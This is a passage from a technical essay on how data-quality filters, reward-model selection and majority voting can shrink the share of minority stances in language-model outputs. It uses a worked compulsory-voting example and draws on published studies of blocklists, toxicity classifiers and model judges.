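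Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, do without named viewpoints. They use embeddings to place every human and model text as a point in space, with similar meanings close together. They then set a radius ε, the median distance from a human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. If H is the set of human texts and M the set of model texts, coverage is the share of human texts that have a model text within that radius:

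$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|\{h\in H:\min_{m\in M}\lVert h-m\rVert\le\varepsilon\}|}{|H|}$$

They also count how many model texts fall within ε of any human text. For comparison, they repeat both measurements with a second, equally large sample of human texts in place of the model's. The table shows average results for five open models at two temperatures.

| | Uses for an object | Lists of unrelated words | Harry Potter fan fiction |
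|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts that models reached | 35.2% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| Human texts that other people reached | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Model texts near a human text | 94.4% | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Other people's texts near a human text | 90.0% | 93.0% | 89.9% |

The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses, those far from the centre of the human sample. In fan fiction, the passages they missed were more likely to contain fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

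Between 7% and 10% of the second human sample fell outside the region marked out by the first. Distance from known human texts is therefore poor evidence that a text is noise. Yang and colleagues describe the model texts that fell outside at the higher temperature as arguably less useful, but even at that temperature, a smaller share of model texts than of human texts fell outside.

None of the three tasks involved taking a stance, and closeness in meaning may not reliably show whether two texts take the same one. "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they may be very close by this measure.

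### When a rewording looks like a new view

A reference set depends on an accurate count of viewpoints, and language models often do the counting. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do it in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that arranges debates into arguments for and against. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion as five Reddit-style comments of about 100 words each. The researchers then joined several of these comments into one passage, so that some opinions appeared more than once in different words, and asked models how many distinct opinions it contained.

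Twelve models each counted the opinions correctly in between 6% and 36% of 500 passages, while people did so in 44%. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. In one of these passages, eight texts expressed only four opinions, and four of the eight said in different ways that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity.

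The 47 passages are the hardest ones, so the split may differ in the rest. People also found the task difficult, with an average error of 1.01 opinions, slightly worse than GPT-4o mini's 0.94. It is difficult partly because there is no fixed rule for when two reasons amount to one opinion.

Counting one view as several can raise or lower a coverage score. Suppose an answer covers four of five views, or 80%. If a model mistakenly splits the missing view into three, the score falls to four of seven, or 57%. If it splits one of the covered views into three instead, the score rises to six of seven, or 86%. A supposed minority view may also be the majority view in unusual words.

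Models were better at recognising which side a text took than which specific opinion it expressed. When matching a rewritten text to its original opinion, eleven of the twelve models chose the right opinion 66% to 85% of the time, and an opinion on the right side of the debate 77% to 95% of the time. A count of yes and no answers is therefore more trustworthy than a count of distinct reasons. But when the models had to judge which side a mixed passage favoured, 20 of the 34 passages that they all misjudged contained texts that conceded a point before arguing the opposite. A defence of an unpopular position may well begin with such a concession, as in "Compulsory voting does limit freedom, but so does jury service."

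### Keeping a rare text because people hold its view

A reference set suggests a simple rule for filters, which rests on the following argument:

1. A permissively sampled text takes a stance that is rare among the model's samples.
2. Real people hold that stance.
3. A text that coherently expresses a position people hold is not noise.
4. A quality filter should remove only noise.
5. The filter should therefore keep the text.

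The third step needs the word "coherently" because the comparison has to include the reason as well as the verdict. "Yes, because the ballot is older than its own Tuesday" takes a side that millions of people take, but no supporter of compulsory voting would recognise the reason. The ungrammatical answer about the uncle who reads about the candidates gives a reason that supporters do use, so the rule keeps it.

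**The match may be chance.** On a yes-or-no question, any text that gives an answer will match someone's view. Longer reference sets also make accidental matches more likely. Suppose a lenient judge wrongly matches a meaningless text to any given view 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. The judge will then match the text to at least one view 14% of the time if the set has three views, and 40% of the time if it has ten.

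A researcher can measure how often broken texts get a match by running some known examples through the same judge. A match is strong evidence only if broken texts seldom get one, and the same is true of a model's approval of its own reasons.

Stricter matching can help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) found that words repeated from the question made different opinions look alike. Its method masks those words and accepts a pair only if each text is the other's closest match. It then removes both texts from the pool so that no reference view can match twice. But a machine generated the reference views, and people only reviewed them afterwards. A match therefore shows that people found the view acceptable, but not that anyone had volunteered it.

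Even a perfect match does not show that the model learned the view, because the text may have begun with an unlikely token drawn by chance. The rule still works for deciding which texts to keep, since a reader looking for arguments gets the same ones however the text began. But a researcher estimating how many of the model's answers reflect learned views needs evidence from repeated samples and related questions before counting the text.

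**A reference set may omit legitimate views.** Wu and Bodhwani propose pairing coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that appear in the reference set. This stops a model from scoring well by producing every position it can. But if a model gives six views and four are in the set, the other two could be inventions or views that the survey missed. A survey with 60 respondents per question could quite plausibly miss a view that 1% of people hold. Even a good argument will be absent from every reference set if it is new.

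The rule can accommodate this if researchers treat a match as a reason to keep a text but don't discard a text just because it lacks one. They could also survey people about the unmatched views. OvertonBench already had participants vote on some statements written by a language model, so that the earliest participants had something to vote on. Adding the unmatched views to such a survey would take about 300 respondents for a 95% chance of reaching at least one person from a group of 1%. People sometimes agree with statements they would never have thought of, so the survey should include the Tuesday rule to show how often that happens.

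**Some views that people hold are false or harmful.** Some parents believe that children should not have the measles vaccine, and a medical chatbot should not give that advice however many people share the belief. The fourth step therefore fails as a rule for products, because their filters have purposes other than removing noise. But being false or harmful does not make text noise. The practical answer is to decide separately whether text is noise and whether it is harmful, and to record the reason for each removal. If 40 answers disappear, a researcher can tell whether the filter rejected them as nonsense or as dangerous.

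Even with separate decisions, someone must judge what is false or harmful, and a judge who shares the majority's opinion may mistake an unpopular view for a dangerous one. Asking the judge to name the harm and who would suffer it makes such mistakes easier to find. When a text is rejected for a factual claim, keeping it on record allows the judgment to be corrected later. In the 1920s, for example, many geologists would have marked a text as false for saying that the continents move.

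## Filters that score fluency or resemblance to approved text

Few quality filters record why they removed a text. The four common kinds are perplexity thresholds, classifiers trained on reference text, blocklists and toxicity scores. None checks a text's stance on a question, but each can change how common a stance is among the remaining texts.

### How a filter changes the minority share

Suppose a filter keeps a fraction a of the coherent texts that take the minority stance and a fraction b of the other coherent texts. If the minority share is q before filtering, the surviving minority texts make up qa of the original coherent texts and the surviving majority texts make up (1 − q)b. The new minority share is therefore

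$$q'=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

The same result is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

A filter affects the minority share only through the ratio of its pass rates for minority and majority texts. A harsh filter that deletes half of each group leaves the share unchanged, while a milder one that keeps 99% of the majority texts and 80% of the minority texts lowers a share of 4.3% to 3.5%.

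In the example of 1,000 answers about compulsory voting, suppose a filter has these pass rates:

| | Before | Pass rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent yes | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Coherent no | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| Broken | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Minority share | 4.3% | | 2.7% |

This filter works well by the usual standards, removing 54 of the 60 broken texts and getting 93% of its decisions right, but it also deletes 40% of the coherent defences of compulsory voting. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such defence, a reader needs 69 coherent answers from the unfiltered set or 109 from the filtered set. Adding a second filter with the same pass rates and independent errors reduces the minority share to 1.7%.

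### What each filter measures

**Perplexity thresholds** remove text that a language model finds too hard to predict. For a text of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that developers use to clean training data. They train a small model on the whole collection, calculate each passage's perplexity (how hard it is for the model to predict) and discard the passages farthest from the median in either direction. The lower limit removes repetitive text, which is very easy to predict.

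How this affects a minority stance depends on the length of the answer. If a model answers yes 4% of the time, a one-word "yes" has a perplexity of 25 and a one-word "no" has a perplexity of 1.04, so almost any upper limit removes every yes. In a longer answer, one unlikely word hardly matters. The 20-token civics-textbook defence of compulsory voting has a perplexity of 2.2, though "compulsory" had a probability of only 8%. The oddly worded rejection, with its phrase about a christening, has a perplexity of 5.3. A limit of 3 would remove the rejection, which takes the majority stance, and keep the defence. (These figures assume that the model sees the question when it scores the answer.)

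**Classifiers trained on reference text** score how closely a text resembles a collection that the developers trust. OpenAI used one to select web pages for GPT-3. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. The classifier gives each word or short sequence of words a weight and adds up the weights. It cannot check whether a sentence makes sense, so "the ballot is older than its own Tuesday" could easily pass.

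**Blocklists** remove any text that contains a listed word, however the word is used. The best-studied example is the blocklist for C4, a collection of web pages used to train models such as Google's T5. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was originally made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions.

**Toxicity scores** estimate how likely readers are to find a text rude or offensive. The most widely used come from Google's Perspective, which was trained on human ratings and scores each text from 0 to 1. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments that Perspective scored as toxic but readers did not consider toxic. Profanity accounted for 82% of them, including the harmless "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff".

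Other moderation tools also depend heavily on particular words. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 comments through the automatic moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch. In some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, the tool blocked all of them.

The table applies the four filters to some answers about compulsory voting. The verdicts are guesses based on how the filters work.

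| Answer | Perplexity | Reference classifier | Blocklist or toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument for yes in standard prose | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ungrammatical argument about the uncle | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Sound argument for yes with a swear word | Pass | Uncertain | Fail |
| "The ballot is older than its own Tuesday" | Uncertain | Pass | Pass |
| Fluent text that contradicts itself | Pass | Pass | Pass |

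The filters would probably remove two of the three coherent arguments and keep at least one of the two broken texts, but they would keep a conventional defence of the minority stance.

### What filters remove from human writing

When a filter deletes a model's "yes" answer, it may be hard to tell whether the text expressed a view or only appeared to. Human writing is a clearer test, because most of the deleted texts were written by someone who meant something by them. The main studies concern filters for training data, and several are now quite old.

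Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They labelled each document's variety of English using a classifier based on tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in other varieties. The pass rates for African American and White-aligned English were therefore 58% and 93.8%, a ratio of 0.62, which is almost the same as the 0.63 in the voting example.

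Much of the deleted text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into clusters and found that only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in deleted documents, some of which discussed same-sex marriage laws.

These figures depend on the dialect labels, which turned out to be unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 documents that the same classifier had labeled as that dialect. Even among documents labeled with more than 90% confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Part of the 42% may therefore be spam, which a filter should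 remove.

The blocklist also can't be the main reason the dialect is rare in C4. By the classifier's count, the dialect made up 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied and 0.08% after.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters on web text. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. The researchers selected these texts with the dialect classifier, at a confidence of 80% or more, so the same doubt applies. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, although Wikipedia is written in very standard English.

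Gururangan and colleagues applied their copy of GPT-3's filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest, and together school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers.

Topic and style had larger effects. In a sample of opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. If a model's defences of compulsory voting tend to be personal stories and its rejections read like newspaper editorials, this filter will favour the rejections.

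The filter did not measure accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. They also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English test. The essay question and the examiner's grade together explained 71% of the variation in the filter's scores, and nearly all of that came from the question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on group travel.

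In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found that topic affected what filters kept in a much larger collection too. They ran ten filters on a random page from each of 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves. The classifiers favoured whatever was common in their reference text. One trained on Wikipedia kept more pages from sites about research and universities, and fewer from the sites of cleaning companies.

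Filters that measure resemblance to Wikipedia in different ways can score the same topics differently. Lucy and colleagues compared average scores across topics and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the Wikipedia classifier and a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia.

The same study suggests that filters do not always remove minority views at a higher rate. One filter, which used simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words such as "the", deleted 16% of pages from the sites of self-described atheists, compared with 26% for individuals in general and 42% for jewellery designers. Atheists are a minority in the United States, where many of the sites come from, but a blog in full sentences easily satisfies these rules. The evidence is indirect, since a page from an atheist's site may have nothing to do with religion.

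### When rarity looks like noise

Work by Seo and colleagues shows that a filter can treat a text as noise just because little else resembles it. Their filter replaces perplexity with a faster measure based on how common each token is in the whole collection. It discards passages whose tokens are unusually common or rare on average, or whose token frequencies vary by an unusual amount.

One experiment tested how the filter treats a minority language by mixing Chinese text into an English collection and using only the average frequency to flag the most extreme 10% of passages. With one Chinese passage for every hundred English ones, the filter flagged nearly all the Chinese text. When the amount of Chinese text exceeded 20% of the amount of English, the filter flagged it at about the same rate as random selection would.

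Seo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a model cannot learn Chinese from a handful of passages. The same behaviour would be a serious fault for someone looking for rare views. But minority and majority stances differ much less than Chinese and English do. Arguments for and against compulsory voting use mostly the same words, so their average token frequencies should be close.

Their experiments also show that a higher average score can hide a loss on some tasks. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on 20 tasks. Perplexity filtering raised the overall score from 5.8 to 8.2 but lowered the score for symbolic problems, such as mathematics, from 13.2 to 7.9. The researchers suspect that the filter removed a small amount of text that was useful for these problems. They acknowledge that any filter that discards outliers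 may lose valuable minority data.

### A filter applied after sampling

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested a filter on GPT-2's own output. They gave the model the first halves of tweets in African American English and of equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. The model wrote ten continuations of each, and a toxicity classifier chose the least toxic. The researchers also tried three methods that change the model or steer it as it writes.

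Human raters compared the results with ordinary GPT-2 output. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality fell more after prompts in African American English. The text was especially likely to change the subject. This matters for stances because an off-topic answer doesn't express a position on the question.

Xu and colleagues blame the data used to train the toxicity classifier. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities. The classifier therefore learns to treat the dialect and words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. The experiment used only 100 prompts and a now-obsolete model, but any filter trained on similar ratings could have the same fault.

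### From style to stance

The argument that these filters remove minority stances has two premises: the filters remove some kinds of writing more often than others, and minority stances appear more often in those kinds of writing. There is good evidence for the first premise, despite the poor dialect labels. The studies of dialect, topic and authorship did not test the second.

A filter that responds to style would greatly reduce the minority share only if stance and style were strongly linked. Suppose a filter responds only to dialect and, like C4's blocklist, passes 58% of text in the disfavoured dialect and 93.8% of text in the other. If 20% of the yes answers and 5% of the no answers are in the disfavoured dialect, the minority share falls only from 4.3% to 4.0%. It would fall to 2.7% only if every yes were in that dialect and every no in the other.

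Topic should also matter less than it does in web text, because answers to one question mostly share a topic. It could still have some effect if, for example, one side discusses poverty and the other discusses fines.

Toxicity scores are the most likely of the four to differ by stance, because one side of a dispute may need offensive words to make its point. For *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023), researchers labelled German posts from Telegram and Twitter by stance. Among the about 680 posts that concerned antisemitism, Perspective gave higher scores to those that criticised it than to those that endorsed it on four of five measures, including toxicity and insult. A cutoff could therefore remove more of the criticism than of the antisemitism.

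Some of this difference may come from the platforms, since most of the critical posts were from Twitter and most of the antisemitic ones from Telegram. Mihaljević and Steffen also compared two sentences on a similar topic. The critical one again scored far higher, but a single pair is weak evidence. They suggest that mentions of Nazis and the Holocaust raise the scores.

Toxicity scores can also match some people's opinions better than others'. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. Both correlations were weak: 0.29 for raters who held more racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who held fewer.

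Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured how far a toxicity filter shifted the distribution of embeddings of 5 million political tweets from the United States. Deleting tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 removed 3% of the total, but shifted the distribution about as much as deleting four of the 67 topics at random, which removed 6%. Deleting as many tweets as the filter did, but at random, had no effect. Nearly all of the filter's shift was a drop in variance among the remaining tweets.

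This is good evidence that a toxicity filter changes content, but it does not show which stances the filter removed. Tweets about racism, Trump and Black Lives Matter were among the most affected, and people on either side of these subjects may write angrily. Habibi and colleagues point out that counting topics can completely miss the loss of a stance. If one political side wrote half of the tweets on every topic, a filter could delete all of that side's tweets without changing the mix of topics.

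*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) classified samples from several training collections as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Dolma3, a broad collection for training the OLMo 3 model, had 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Dolmino3, a more strictly filtered collection for a later training stage, had 1.66. The right-leaning share of the documents that took a side was therefore slightly higher in Dolmino3, at 38% compared with 36% in Dolma3.

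Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and other curation had only a limited effect on the overall political balance, though the strength of the stances on some issues differed between collections. Their comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because the two collections could also differ in their sources. It also provides little evidence about rare stances, because a filter could remove most of the arguments for replacing elections with a lottery without changing the balance between left and right.

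None of these studies sorted a language model's samples by stance and counted how many a filter kept on each side, and it seems no other study has either.

### How to measure the loss

To measure the pass rates a and b, a researcher labels the samples for stance and coherence before filtering, without seeing their scores, and then calculates how many pass. Rare stances give small samples, which make the estimates imprecise. With only 40 coherent yes answers, an observed pass rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 75%. With 400, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%, but collecting that many takes 10,000 samples.

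A researcher can test whether the filter responds to stance or style by rewriting each answer in two ways. One version argues for the opposite stance in the same style, and the other keeps the stance but uses plain, standard prose. If only the plain version scores differently from the original, the filter is responding to style. The researcher can then apply the filter to the plain versions and keep the original of each one that passes.

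In a related approach, Habibi and colleagues used a language model to rewrite toxic tweets politely so that a platform could publish the new versions. This reduced both the toxicity and the change in content, but some rewrites lost the original stance. One turned an angry attack on the Prophet Muhammad into a remark that people have described him in various ways.

A rewrite can also add meaning that the original lacked. If a model is asked to put "Yes, because the ballot is older than its own Tuesday" into plain prose, it might produce a decent argument about the long history of voting, and the filter would then keep a meaningless answer. Testing the process on texts known to be broken can again show how often this happens.

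## Filters that pick the best or most common answer

Best-of-n and majority voting are two common filters that compare several answers to the same prompt and keep only one, whereas a perplexity threshold or a blocklist checks one text at a time. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring answer, and majority voting keeps the most frequent one. Both can reduce the share of answers that express a minority stance, even if every sample is coherent.

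### Best-of-n

The score usually comes from a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of responses from which people have picked the better one. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ when the prompt is x:

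$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards r until these probabilities fit the choices people made. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, best-of-n then uses the finished reward model to rerank n responses from the language model and returns the one with the highest reward. Some developers instead use a model judge, an ordinary language model instructed to grade responses.

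Suppose n is 2, a share q of the coherent samples say yes, and a yes beats a no with probability w. The share of yes answers after selection is

$$q'=q^2+2q(1-q)\,w$$

The first term covers the case where both samples are yes answers, and the second covers one of each. In the voting example q is 4.3%. If the scorer picks a yes over a no 30% of the time, best-of-two selection lowers the share of yes answers to 2.6%. If w is 50%, the share stays at q. Any loss therefore comes from the scorer's preference for no answers, which a researcher can measure by pairing yes answers with no answers and counting how often the scorer picks the yes. With 100 independent pairs, an observed 30% has a 95% range of about 21% to 39%.

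For larger n, the winner comes from the top of the score distribution, so the win rate in pairs is not enough to predict the result. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers, and finds that drawing more samples can make the results worse if incorrect answers' scores vary widely. The same reasoning applies to stances. The table assumes normally distributed scores, and in the second and third rows a yes beats a no 30% of the time.

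| Scores of yes answers, compared with no answers | Share after best of 2 | After best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Lower on average, equally spread | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Lower on average, spread twice as wide | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Always lower | 0.2% | Practically 0 |

The third row could describe a scorer that rates most defences of compulsory voting as weak and a few as excellent. With 16 samples, the excellent ones win often enough to raise the share above its starting point. The last row describes one-word answers. A "yes" gets the same reward every time, so if that reward is even slightly below the reward for "no", a "yes" wins only when every sample is "yes".

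A larger n can also let through more bad text. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) applied best-of-n to 1,000 prompts from a collection of film reviews. As n increased from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 to 210.

### Majority voting

Voting needs no scorer, so it can harm a minority without any preference against it. If five samples vote on a yes-or-no question, yes wins only with three votes or more:

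$$P(\text{yes wins})=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

When q is 4.3%, this is 0.07%, or about one vote in 1,400. Even a stance found in 40% of samples wins only 32% of majority votes over five samples and 15% over 25.

Reporting the full tally instead of only the winner preserves each answer's share on average if the votes are random samples, but not if each voter always gives its most likely answer. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had language models play survey respondents and compared two ways of combining their answers. In one, each simulated respondent picked a single option at temperature 0, and the researchers counted the votes. In the other, each respondent wrote down a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these. The averaged probabilities were consistently closer to the human results. Across 964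 questions, the votes were often concentrated on one option, and many options received none.

If a model gives "no" a 96% probability for each of thirty simulated respondents, all thirty will answer no at a temperature of 0. Lee and colleagues also blame the missing options on their personas, which were hard to tell apart because each was built around a single attribute, such as gender. Some options are missing because the sample is small, since even a fair sample of 30 people can miss a rare option.

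Raising the temperature may not restore the missing votes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer opinion questions in character at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the persona and question pairs they repeated.

### A preference for typical text

Best-of-n harms a minority stance only if the scorer tends to give it lower scores, and the people who supply the training data do have one relevant preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct and checked which the raters found more helpful. They modelled the reward as

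$$\text{reward}=U+\alpha\ln p+\varepsilon$$

Here U is the response's real usefulness, ε is noise and p is the probability of the text under a base model, one trained only to predict text. A positive α means that raters favour predictable text. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Predictable responses may also be clearer, so part of this preference could be reasonable.

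As with a perplexity threshold, the harm to a minority stance depends on the length of the answer. Suppose α is 0.57 and applies to the average log-probability per token. A one-word "yes" with a probability of 4.3% would get a reward 1.8 below that of "no", and raters would choose it 14% of the time. The 20-token civics-textbook defence of compulsory voting would get a reward only 0.05 below that of an equally conventional rejection, and raters would choose it 49% of the time. They would choose it 62% of the time over the oddly worded rejection about the christening.

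The preference can also act before anyone draws a sample, because developers use reward models to train language models. Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally good responses, such training raises the base model's probabilities to a power

$$\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

and rescales them to add up to one, where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the base model. This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. With γ = 2, a one-word yes falls from 4.3% to 0.2%, and the later filter has far fewer yes answers to work with.

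### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle tested seven open reward models directly on opinions, using 493 questions from US opinion surveys. For each question, Elle had each model score every answer option, turned the scores into a distribution and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The closeness of the match depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset of human preferences, the fit to all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the ranking of groups by fit was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was strong within income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), weaker within education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and almost absent within citizenship (0.05). Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect.

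If this pattern holds for newer models, a replacement reward model will often favour the same groups as the old one. The evidence about stances is indirect, though, because a model can fit a group's answers poorly without ranking that group's side of a particular dispute lower. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024. Some of the models were also weak judges of any text. In a test of stereotypes, three of them were about as likely to prefer an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a dog that wants a walk, as either of the relevant ones.

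The distributions also understate how strongly best-of-n would favor the short answer with the highest reward. If the rewards translate into 30% for yes and 70% for no, best-of-n still picks no whenever at least one sample is a no.

### Model judges and ties

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges favour longer answers, their own outputs and answers shown in a particular position, and that fake references and rich formatting sway them. Shuffling the answers keeps the position bias from favouring one stance, but the length bias can still do so if one side's arguments tend to run longer.

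Many judges barely distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The judge used about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. Picking the top-scoring response, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

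Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked better. On a set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, ties protect a minority stance, so a judge that ties less often but has the same bias removes more of it. If the judge breaks ties at random and otherwise favours a yes 30% of the time, best-of-two leaves 3.6% yes responses when 60% of pairs tie and 2.7% when 4% do.

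### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, plus 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the average ratings with perplexity-based scores from 56 language models and with scores from six reward models and four model judges. All three kinds of score tracked the human averages less well where raters disagreed, and also where responses were of similar quality.

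Part of that drop is expected. Responses of similar quality have similar average ratings, and a correlation shrinks when one of its variables varies less. If the overall correlation were 0.5, halving the spread of the human ratings would lower it to about 0.28 without the scorer getting worse. Average ratings are also less precise where raters disagree.

The finding doesn't establish a bias against minority views either. A scorer that assigns random scores to contested answers would correlate poorly with people's ratings but leave the minority share unchanged. Jiang and colleagues worry that scorers give different scores to answers that people like equally, so that training or selection favours one of them for no good reason. Sorting the rated responses by stance could help show whether the answer that loses out is usually the one with the rarer stance.

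The paper is better known for its claim that language models produce very similar answers, both to themselves and to one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three parts of that claim:

- Two clusters: Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two groups, rivers and weavers. In a new set of 750 responses, 80.5% used a river, but there were many rarer images, and the weaver was only the fourth most common. In 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.
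- The baseline: the original paper compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded the original threshold of 0.8. The original pairs still exceeded it two to three times as often, so part of the effect survives.
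- The remedy: Jiang and colleagues called for changes to training after finding that min-p sampling left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase diversity, and that rewording the prompt does increase it on measures based on embeddings.

They don't examine the result about judges and reward models, so it still stands, subject to the statistical caveats above. Their correction on the first point also matters for filtering, because when one image dominates but many rare ones remain, a filter can remove the rare ones. If 80.5% of answers use a river, a vote over five of them will produce a river majority about 95% of the time.

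### Sorting by stance before filtering

The main remedy is to sort the samples by stance and then filter for coherence within each group. A scorer's preference for "no" answers then does no harm, because it never compares a "yes" with a "no".

The cutoff has to be set separately for each group, because a single cutoff reintroduces the scorer's preference. Keeping the same percentage of each group is not quite right either. In the running example, 60 of the 1,000 answers read as yes and 920 as no, and each group includes 20 broken texts. Keeping the best 90% of each group leaves 54 yes answers and 828 no answers. Only 40 of the yes answers are coherent, so at least 14 of the 54 are broken even if the ranking is perfect.

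A better method is to label a random sample from each group by hand, estimate how many texts in the group are coherent, and keep that many of the highest-scoring ones. Here that means keeping 40 yes answers and 900 no answers, which restores the 4.3% share of yes answers. An imperfect ranking can still keep broken texts in place of coherent ones without changing the count. If eight of the 40 yes answers kept are broken, the apparent share is still 4.3%, but coherent yes answers make up only about 3.4% of the coherent texts.

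Broken text is a bigger problem in the smaller group, here the yes answers. A stance classifier would probably count "Yes, because the ballot is older than its own Tuesday" as a yes, even though it makes no sense. Suppose a scorer ranks a coherent text above a broken one 80% of the time, and the researcher keeps the higher-scoring text from each pair within a group. If one in three yes answers was broken at the start, one in five of those kept still is. Among the no answers, the broken share falls to 0.9%. The minority group therefore needs a stricter filter, with more candidates for each text kept.

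The method also depends on correct sorting. If a classifier mislabels 5% of coherent texts in each direction, it puts 38 of the 40 real "yes" answers in the "yes" group, along with 45 answers that argue against compulsory voting. The minority share appears to double to 8.8%, but more than half of the group is mislabeled. Because the scorer favors "no" answers, a filter that keeps the higher-scoring half of this group would, in the worst case, keep only the mislabeled ones.

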